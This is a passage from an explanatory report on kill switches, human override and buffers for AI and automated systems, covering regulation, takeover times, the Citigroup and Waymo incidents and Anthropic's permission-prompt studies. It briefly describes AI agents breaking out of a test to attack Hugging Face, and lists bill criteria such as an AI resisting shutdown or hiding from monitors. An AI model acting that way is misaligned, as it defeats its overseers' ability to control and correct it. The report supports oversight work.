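Much of the NCSC's other advice would make a stop faster or more precise. It recommends a separate identity for each agent, credentials with the shortest workable lifetime, and logs that nobody can alter. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's summary, explains that separate identities let a company find and switch off the one agent that is misbehaving. The NCSC also suggests that organisations might first run agents during office hours, when more people are there to intervene.

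The NCSC ranks network access in four levels. Heaton lists them as unrestricted internet access, access to an approved list of destinations, access only to the model's own service, and no outside access, with the model inside the sandbox. The level affects how an operator can stop the agent. At the third level, cutting a single connection separates the agent from its model and the outside world. At the fourth, there is no outside connection to cut, so the operator has to stop the process or the machine.

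Someone also needs the authority to use the kill switch. In May 2026 the NCSC advised teams to decide before deployment who can stop an agent if something goes wrong, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in an NCSC statement on recent AI incidents that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

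### How often stops happen, and how to rehearse them

Incident records give some idea of how often people stop a harmful AI system. Perez had two language models from different companies independently classify about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In about 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, people mostly lacked the authority to intervene in cases of fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring, and mostly lacked the technical means in cases involving vehicles, robots and AI agents.

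The 80% is not the failure rate of kill switches, because a stop that works before anyone is harmed may never enter the database, and some harms, such as publishing a fake video, are complete before anyone could react. Language models also classified the cases, so individual classifications may be wrong. The finding about missing elements is more useful, because it suggests that a better switch alone would not have helped in many of the cases.

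A company can learn more about its kill switch by rehearsing its use. The retailer could press the switch at a quiet hour, note the time, and search the payment company's records for refunds that arrived later. Refunds normally go out at seven a second, so a ten-second delay would leave about 70 late payments in the records. The same search would reveal the overnight job if it was running during the rehearsal.

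One successful rehearsal is weak evidence that a kill switch is reliable. If the switch works in all 12 monthly rehearsals, the retailer can be 95% confident only that it fails less than 22% of the time. After 52 successful weekly rehearsals, that limit falls to about 6%. These calculations assume that the system stays the same, so the retailer should also rehearse after any change that adds a new way to send payments.

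Operators also need to end a rehearsal carefully. In October 2011, ten months before its trading collapse, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with artificial data. One trading desk was still using those data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then restricted the hours of the desk's system, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. According to the SEC, it did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

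## Legal duties and powers to stop an AI system

Knight Capital was free to disconnect its trading software, but it had no procedure for doing so. A law can require a company to be able to stop its system, let a regulator order a stop, and determine who pays if the stop was a mistake. Trading firms have had such duties for years. The rules for AI in general are newer, and in the United States the main federal proposals are still bills.

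### Automated trading

The SEC's Market Access Rule, also called Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or that let customers do so through them. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch. Instead, a broker needs automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if the order:

- would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit
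- has a price or size outside set bounds
- appears to be a duplicate

The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight.

These controls block orders before they can reach the exchange and do damage, so they need no deadline for a stop. Their weakness is that the rule requires "appropriate" thresholds but gives no figures, and a broker that chooses a very high one can still lose a lot of money before the controls respond.

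The European Union requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. The rule is in Article 12 of Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018. A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all trading venues it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can stop the source of a problem without stopping everything. Its compliance staff must have access to the kill switch or be able at any time to reach someone who has access.

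Cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't undo completed trades, which caused Knight's losses, or stop an algorithm from sending new orders. Other parts of RTS 6 restrict new orders by requiring firms to cap the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. Firms must also limit how many times in a row a strategy can run. When a strategy reaches that limit, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on.

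RTS 6 also requires a firm's monitoring system to raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, but it sets no fixed deadline for staff, who must then act "as soon as possible". An algorithm that built up a position as fast as Knight's did would add about $12.5 million in five seconds and lose roughly $900,000 of that.

A companion regulation requires trading venues to have their own kill switch. A venue can use it at a firm's request if the firm is technically unable to cancel its orders, or after the venue's operator or a regulator has suspended the firm. The retailer could ask for a similar arrangement in its contract with the payment company, which could then block refunds if the retailer's controls failed.

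### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies a more general duty to systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure, and others because they are part of regulated products such as medical devices. A retailer's refund system would probably not qualify.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to override its output and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

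These duties were to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The Act also lets public authorities intervene. A national authority that finds a system in breach of the rules can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days. That may be reasonable for a flawed design, but it is far too slow for a fault in progress. A system losing money as fast as the refund software does under the courier fault would lose about $29 million in those three weeks. For general-purpose models, such as large language models, the European Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine it if it does not comply.

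### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, is the most detailed of the American proposals. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, but only if the company offers the system to others, for example as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security could change these definitions by rule.

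The bill would work as follows:

1. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department issues rules on what companies must be able to do. They must be able to stop a model from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.
2. A company that learns of a "covered incident" reports it within 15 days.
3. If the secretary of homeland security determines that such an incident has occurred, the secretary can order the company to take proportionate action. The secretary must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.
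4. The company carries out the order. It also preserves the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and operating records, notifies users where practicable, and confirms that it has complied.
5. The department verifies this through an audit, an inspection or the company's data.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not the government, keeps control of the servers and carries out the order. It also lists milder measures that a company could have to provide, such as slower processing, disabling individual capabilities and moving customers to a backup or older version. However, the bill only requires the department to consider these measures when it writes the rules, so they might not become mandatory.

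### Which incidents would count

Under the bill, an incident counts if the system does any of the following outside structured testing:

- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend
- causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended behaviour

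Most ordinary faults involve neither resistance nor concealment, so they would have to meet the last of these tests. If the refund software approved everything, its wrong payments would take nearly ten days to reach $100 million. The courier fault would take more than two months. At Knight's average rate, a system would lose $100 million in about ten minutes, and the consultation could begin only after that. The emergency power is therefore better suited to a long-running problem, such as an AI system that resists control, than to a sudden fault.

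The bill might not have covered the summer's best-known incident, the attack on Hugging Face, either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model. Lawyers could argue that the testing exemption ended once the agents broke out, especially since the bill defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. But an unreleased model would still have earned no revenue.

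The bill might also miss new models. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so it might not be covered during its first year unless the department treated successive versions as one technology. Excluding the newest models would be odd, because they are usually the least familiar.

### Other proposals in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler rule. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the company decide when to use it. According to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026), Kennedy tried on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first.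 Kennedy rejected this as a further delay.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is mainly about audits and assessments of AI developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could therefore act before any harm occurred, possibly against a model still in testing, whereas Lieu and Moran's bill allows an emergency order only after an incident.

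WLRN also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two other House members announced on 9 September. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop ways to discover and control AI agents. The agency's guidelines would cover how organisations can track agents and verify who built them. This could help people stop agents sooner in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI took days to identify the agents as its own.

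None of these proposals was close to becoming law. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for votes on the Senate's AI bills. According to Broadband Breakfast, the AI Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it doesn't pass by then, it will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, where Lieu will have more influence because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

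### The argument over mandatory switches

The main argument for a mandatory switch is that companies may not build and maintain one voluntarily. A working switch costs money every year and brings no return until something goes wrong. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a requirement to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems. Lieu has also argued that the risk is growing because AI now takes actions as well as answering questions. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, compares this ability to a driver's foot ready at the brake.

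The bill does not require companies to test that shutdown mechanism, though the department could include drills in its rules. The department would publish standards for shutting down a system, but they would be voluntary. The required audit comes only after a company has confirmed that it carried out an emergency order.

Critics doubt that a federal mandate would help. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a generally pro-free-market think tank, says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about emergency orders, because they require consultation. But his objection doesn't apply to the duty on companies, which could use their own switches without waiting for an order.

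Thierer also fears that companies would do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. This could happen, but the minimum would still be an improvement at a company that had no working switch. Lieu wants any federal standard to let states set stricter ones.

Reason also describes concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but the dates don't support this very well. Lieu's office wrote the US House of Representatives draft, which is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The incident may still have drawn attention to the bill.

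Paul objects that a broad mandate would reach ordinary uses of AI. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu and Moran's thresholds would exclude a doctor's practice, but not necessarily the large model behind its software. If the government ordered that model shut down, the prescription software would stop too. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about business continuity. Under the bill, the department must consider disruption to critical infrastructure, but companies need not provide a backup.

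A narrow order also works only if the company can separate the users it covers from the rest. Anthropic could not do this in June 2026, when an order about foreign nationals led it to withdraw two models from everyone. The bill's requirement to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use would help in some such cases, but a company would still need a way to determine users' nationality.

A shutdown also stops only the copies a company controls. If the company has published the model's weights, people who downloaded them can keep running the model on their own machines, and no rule can recall those copies. Customers can also switch to a competitor's model, which might have the same weakness. The sponsors seem aware of the problem with published weights, because the department must consider how a company makes its weights available when the department updates the definitions.

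### Who pays for a wrong order

A trading firm that uses its own kill switch generally bears the cost of its own mistake, but a company that stops a system on a government's orders has to pay for the government's decision.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to decide, and a request left unanswered would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill provides no compensation if an order turns out to be wrong, and it does not protect a company whose customers sue because it obeyed. Those disputes would depend on contracts and other laws.

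A company with $500 million a year in revenue from its model would lose about $7 million in sales during a mistaken five-day shutdown. One with $7.3 billion would lose $100 million, or $20 million a day, which is the maximum penalty for defying an emergency order. A larger company could lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in penalties for refusing. The government could still ask a court to enforce the order, but that takes time.

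### Time limits for the stop

If a duty to stop an AI system has no time limit, a company could comply with it and still stop the system too late when a fault develops at machine speed.

| Rule or bill | Status in late November 2026 | What the company must be able to stop | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule | In force | Orders that exceed set limits | Before the order reaches the exchange |
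| RTS 6 | In force | All unexecuted orders | "Immediately", with alerts within 5 seconds |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk AI systems | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Very large commercial AI systems | None |

The AI Kill Switch Act uses the phrase "as soon as practicable" only for preserving the weights, notifying users and confirming that the company has carried out the order. The department could set a time limit in its rules or in an individual order. California's SB 1047 was similarly vague, requiring developers to be able to shut down their largest models "promptly". The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

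A regulator could require each company to set a deadline for stopping its AI system, based on the loss the company can tolerate, and to meet that deadline in a drill. A single time limit for every system would make little sense, because faults do damage at very different speeds.

The bill also exempts a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This exemption could weaken any limit the department set, because a company whose kill switch failed during an emergency might avoid a penalty by repairing it afterwards.

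## Manual override and human approval

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to override a high-risk system, but a person with the power to intervene may still be too slow. The time they have depends partly on the role the company gives them.

### Three roles for a person

A company can require a person to approve each action before it happens. The retailer's software could recommend refunds and leave an employee to release the money. A fault in the software then couldn't issue refunds faster than the employee approved them. But every refund would have to wait, and an inattentive employee might approve refunds that should be refused.

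Alternatively, the system can act on its own while a person supervises and intervenes if necessary. An employee might watch refunds on a screen and press a stop button if they look wrong. Normal refunds go out without delay, but so do wrong ones until the employee notices the problem, understands it and acts.

In a full takeover, a person must both stop the system and do its job. A driver whose automated car hands back control has to steer immediately. The retailer's staff could not decide 600 claims a minute by hand, so most claims would have to wait.

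### How long people take

The most thorough measurements of takeover time come from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how soon drivers took over after a warning or a critical event, in cars that controlled at least their own steering and speed.

In experiments, drivers who have to take over from an automated car typically respond within a few seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when a sound or vibration alerted them. Drivers who were holding a device or looking away from the road took longer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates an alert with a 64.7% shorter take-over time, for example less than three seconds instead of eight.

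The average takeover time is a poor guide to safety. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that some drivers take much longer, and that collisions happen in these unusually slow cases. The 129-study analysis also measured how soon drivers took over, not how well they drove afterwards. Drivers who had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment were quicker, so someone facing their first one on a real road may be slower than the average.

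Drivers also have an easier task than most people who supervise software, because they can see the road and usually choose only between braking and steering. An engineer may first have to find out which of several programs is at fault. Cloudflare's engineers took almost three hours to stop the faulty file in November 2025. In 2022, a Citigroup trader took about ten minutes to notice a mistaken order and another three and a half to cancel it.

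The table shows what the same delays would cost the retailer if its refund software approved everything, at $7,200 a minute in wrong payments.

| Person | Time to notice | Time to understand and act | Retailer's loss over the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alerted by the car | Almost none | A few seconds | Under $1,000 |
| Citigroup trader | About 10 minutes | 3.5 minutes | About $100,000 |
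| Cloudflare engineers | About 3 minutes | Almost 3 hours | About $1.3 million |

Even the trader's response would be too slow for the Slammer worm or for Knight Capital's fault, which cost an average of about $140 million every 14 minutes.

### Why people perform worse as automation improves

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the rest, including situations nobody planned for. Operators therefore spend most of their time watching a machine that works. When it fails, they need more skill than in normal operation, but they have had less practice. Strauch, in a later paper with the same main title, credits Bainbridge with predicting concerns that have since led to incidents and accidents.

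Aviation shows how skills can fade. The Flight Safety Foundation reported a complaint from an industry audience that airlines expect pilots to handle malfunctions by flying manually, but normally require them to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation* describes pilots who are fully confident only when all the automation is working and are reluctant to switch any of it off, even when something goes wrong.

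According to *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a review of cockpit research, researchers broadly agree that monitoring an automated system makes people less vigilant and encourages them to trust it too much. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions without looking for evidence against them. The review also reports that automation reduces pilots' physical work but increases their mental work, because they have to understand what the system is doing and why.

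An employee who checks 400 refund decisions a day sees four mistakes a day if the software gets one in 100 wrong. If the software improves to one error in 10,000, the employee sees a mistake about every five weeks and has little reason to expect the next decision to be wrong.

The improved system may still be safer overall. If the employee used to catch 80% of the mistakes and now catches only 10%, the number that get through still falls from 20 in every 10,000 claims to about one. The danger is a sudden fault, such as the courier's format change, that produces many mistakes after the employee has stopped expecting any. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes a model in which performance drops abruptly when a highly automated system fails, although the model's threshold for too much automation is vague.

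### Eighteen aviation incidents

Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-examined 18 aviation incidents and accidents to see how automation had helped or hindered the crews. They traced the automated systems' behaviour through each case and looked for mismatches between what the systems were doing, what the crew believed and what was actually happening. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) lists their findings, most of which describe how automation hindered the crews.

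Automation could make an aircraft fault harder to notice, because one system sometimes masked another's malfunction. Sometimes a system compensated for the malfunction until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was even harder to recover from. For example, an autopilot might correct a growing imbalance without alerting the pilots, then disengage and leave them with an aircraft they can barely control.

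It could also make a fault harder to understand. Crews sometimes faced ambiguous or unreliable readings, or so many alerts that the important ones got lost. Safety systems could themselves fail. A missed problem delayed or misled the crew, and a false alert could prompt the wrong action.

Some automated systems counteracted or overrode pilots' attempts to fix problems. Crews could be unsure whether they or a machine controlled a function, and control could return to them late and abruptly. Some faults also sped up events or occurred during busy parts of a flight, which left crews less time to diagnose them.

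Still, the crews played a central part in resolving these problems by changing which automated systems were on and what each was doing. A single switch for everything would not allow that. The retailer's staff should similarly be able to stop automatic refunds for lost parcels without stopping all the others.

The study covers only flights on which something went wrong, so it cannot show how often automation causes or prevents trouble. It is more useful as a list of ways an override can fail even when the pilot is trained and paying attention.

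### Approval prompts in AI coding tools

AI coding agents have produced some of the best recent data on approval before each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026, the figure had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

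A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped paying attention. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, so they don't agree to everything. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so these rejections are weak evidence that they would spot a dangerous command.

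Anthropic tested attention to permission requests more directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have caught about 16. Adding human approval would have raised the share caught by only about half a percentage point. The testers and the software tended to miss the same commands, so a company can't assume that two checks will fail independently.

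The experiment probably doesn't give the true rate for professional programmers at work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. The drop during long sessions may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic, which makes the product, used the results to justify making auto mode the default.

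The automated check is not reliable enough to replace careful review either. In Anthropic's earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Many users had already reduced the number of approval requests they saw. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Supervising the agent this way may be a better use of their attention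 than approving each step, but the agent can do damage before they interrupt it.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order that would have sold $444 billion. The two British regulators that fined the bank, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), published detailed accounts.

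According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a tool the trader could have used to build the order was unavailable. The trader entered the order by hand and typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684.

The trader then checked a field that normally displayed the total value. Its price feed was also unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected number. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

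At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that a trader could override 646 of these (soft blocks) but not the other 65 (hard blocks). The warning about the order's total value was at the bottom of the list and stated only that the value was unavailable because market data were missing.

The box let the trader either cancel everything or override the soft warnings. The trader overrode them without scrolling down. A final box showed a value of about $196 billion for the remaining order, and the trader clicked "OK". The first orders reached the trading program at 08:56:40, so all this took less than a minute. Reading the 711 warnings at one a second would have taken almost 12 minutes.

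| Stage | Amount stopped | Amount remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | – | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Soft warnings and final confirmation | Nothing | $196 billion |
| Rejections for missing data or closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | About $26 billion |
| Trader's cancellation | About $25 billion | $1.4 billion, already sold |

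Controls that needed no human decision stopped about 94% of the order. The trading program also helped by spreading the sales over the day. Even so, a major European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Human supervision failed as well. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the warnings appeared. In six seconds, the system sent that desk 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The desk's staff did not pass them on, but called colleagues and read news services to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Like the emails at Knight Capital, these alerts did not stop the losses.

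The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while checking the desk's overall risk for another reason. The screen showed a rapidly growing position of $800 million that would gain if shares fell, when it should have shown one of about $1.1 billion that would gain if they rose. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, after several attempts. If sales were steady, about $350 million of the $1.4 billion went through after the trader noticed the mistake.

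Citigroup's New York desk had applied a hard limit to the total value of such orders since 2013. The limit was $4 billion, about 70 times what the London trader meant to sell, and would have stopped the whole order. The bank added the same limit in London 11 days after the incident. It also cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

A manual override usually lets a person stop a machine, but the soft warnings let a person bypass a safeguard. Stopping a machine should be quick and easy, while bypassing a safeguard should be difficult, at least for an order thousands of times larger than intended, and might require a second person's approval.

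### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

At Citigroup one person faced too many warnings. At Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, too many cars asked for human help at once.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and sometimes request confirmation that their choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

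On the Saturday of the San Francisco power outage, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out, but they sent requests for confirmation faster than the company could answer them. Some cars waited and added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups.

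According to the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, officials reported at a later city hearing that at least three Waymo cars had also obstructed emergency services during the delays. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and firefighters heading to two fires also found cars in their way. Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had also made it slower to answer its phone line for emergency crews.

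Human approval usually works when requests arise independently, because only a minority of cars need help at any one time. A power cut makes many cars need the same answer at once. Waymo did not say how many requests there were or how long the delays lasted, so its account does not show how many more staff it would have needed.

Waymo is giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively" and send fewer requests for human confirmation. This should reduce the backlog, but it also removes some human checks, so wrong information about a power cut could affect many cars at once. Alternatively, one person could approve a policy for the whole affected area, and individual cars would send requests only about unusual junctions.

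Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could also cut the phone and data connections the cars use to ask for help.

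### When an override works

People can be useful supervisors when alarms are rare enough for them to take each one seriously. Citigroup's trader might have stopped at a single message saying the order was worth $444 billion. But rarity is not enough, because about 83% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The alarm also has to look different from a routine request. The retailer could test this by occasionally planting a false claim and recording how many reviewers catch it.

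The person also needs enough time to respond. If the retailer can tolerate a loss of $10,000, the courier fault leaves about ten minutes. An employee who received an immediate alert and responded as quickly as the Citigroup trader would have time to spare. If the software approved everything, wrong payments would reach $10,000 in less than a minute and a half, so the retailer would need an automatic stop.

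A clear display saves some of that time. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* recommends that cockpit displays show pilots what the automation is doing, what it is trying to achieve, whether it is near its limits, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. Citigroup's screen did not show that its data were invalid, because it replaced a missing price with a believable number. The refund software makes the same mistake when it treats a zero from a failed service as "no risk". A better display would show that the fraud score is missing.

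Finally, the person needs authority to stop the system without being punished for a false alarm. Suppose an employee thinks the software may be approving everything and would need ten minutes to check. Stopping it costs $5,000 in delays, while letting it run costs $72,000 if the suspicion is right. The employee should stop it if the chance of a real fault is more than about 7%. At that threshold, about 13 out of 14 stops would be false alarms. An employer that criticised people for each false alarm would teach them to wait too long before stopping the system.

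### What human approval costs

Having employees approve every refund would be expensive. At 20 seconds per refund, reviewing 420 refunds a minute would take 140 employees, who would cost $4,200 an hour at $30 each. Wrong payments normally come to $14,400 an hour, so the reviewers would have to catch at least 29% of them to pay for themselves. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would save only about $2,000 an hour.

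During the courier fault, wrong payments rise to $72,000 an hour. Catching 13.6% of that would save almost $10,000 an hour, but the reviewers might catch almost nothing because they would see the same wrong delivery records as the software. To catch more, they would have to contact the courier or the customer, which takes far longer than 20 seconds.

Approval also slows the people who use a system. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't. Some of the difference may come from the kind of programmer who chooses auto mode.

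The retailer can reduce these costs by reserving human approval for decisions that are rare, expensive or hard to reverse, such as an unusually large refund or a change to the fraud threshold. Restarting after an automatic stop is also well suited to human approval. Software can halt payments within seconds, and an employee can then take half an hour to find the cause while the claims wait. The EU's trading rules already take this approach when a strategy runs too many times in a row, with software stopping it and a person deciding whether to restart it.

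## Spare capacity, waiting time and other buffers

Reserving human approval for a few important decisions works only if someone is free to make them. A company with just enough reviewers for its average workload will often have nobody free. Slack loosens tight coupling because a fault has to use up the spare time, staff, stock or money before it reaches the next part of the system. Slack can also mean holding a system's output until someone has checked it.

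### Five kinds of buffer

A buffer is a particular reserve of slack. The table gives an example of each main kind in an AI deployment.

| Buffer | Example | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The retailer holds large refunds for a day, so staff can still cancel them | When the day ends |
| Capacity | It employs more reviewers than it needs on an average day | When all of them are busy |
| Stock | A shop whose software orders its goods keeps an extra week's supply, in case the software orders too little | After about a week |
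| Money | The retailer sets aside $10,000 to cover wrong refunds | After about ten minutes of the courier fault |
| Reversibility | It pays refunds as store credit, which it can cancel | When customers spend the credit |

Each kind of buffer suits different faults. Spare reviewers help if the software refers too many claims to them, but they do nothing about the courier fault, because the software approves those claims without referring them to a reviewer. A money reserve helps with any fault, but only by paying for the damage.

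Being able to reverse an action is valuable when faults are slow to detect. With ten audits an hour, the courier fault costs about $820,000 before anyone recognises it. If the retailer had paid in store credit and customers had spent 40% of it by then, cancelling the rest would reduce the loss to $328,000. Staff would still have to work out which refunds were wrong. Many customers would rather have their money, and the law may entitle them to it.

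### Why a queue needs idle reviewers

Suppose the refund software refers 2% of claims, or 720 an hour, to human reviewers. Each case takes three minutes, so a reviewer can handle 20 an hour, and 36 reviewers can handle exactly 720.

That is not enough, because cases arrive unevenly. In a quiet minute some reviewers have nothing to do, and they cannot save that time for later. In a busy minute a queue forms, and the team has no spare time to clear it. Over the long run the queue grows without limit.

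Utilisation is the share of their time that reviewers spend working on cases. In the simplest model of a queue, with a single reviewer and cases that arrive at random and vary in length, the mean time from a case's arrival to its completion is

service time / (1 − utilisation)

At 80% utilisation this is five service times, or 15 minutes. At 95% it is twenty service times, or an hour.

A team that shares one queue does much better than this formula suggests, since a case has to wait only if every reviewer is busy. The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish mathematician who studied telephone exchanges, gives the probability of that. If the probability is P, the service time s and the number of reviewers c, the mean wait before a review starts is

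P × s / (c − 36)

where 36 is the number of reviewers the work would occupy if they were never idle.

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Cases that have to wait | Mean wait in a shared queue | Mean wait if each reviewer has a separate queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 100% | Eventually all | No limit | No limit |
| 38 | 95% | 66% | 59 seconds | 54 minutes |
| 40 | 90% | 41% | 19 seconds | 27 minutes |
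| 45 | 80% | 10% | 2 seconds | 12 minutes |

Two spare reviewers therefore seem to be enough on an ordinary day. The shared queue loses much of its advantage if the reviewers are not interchangeable. If only one can read Portuguese, for example, claims in Portuguese wait in a separate queue for that person.

### When referrals triple

Now suppose the fraud-scoring service starts returning uncertain scores, and the software refers 6% of claims instead of 2%. Reviewers then receive 2,160 claims an hour, but a team of 45 can handle only 900. The queue grows by 1,260 an hour, and a claim that arrives at the end of the first hour will wait 84 minutes.

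The queue does not disappear when engineers repair the service. The team can then handle 180 more cases an hour than arrive, so it needs another seven hours to catch up. In general, the recovery time is

length of fault × (arrivals during fault − capacity) / (capacity − normal arrivals)

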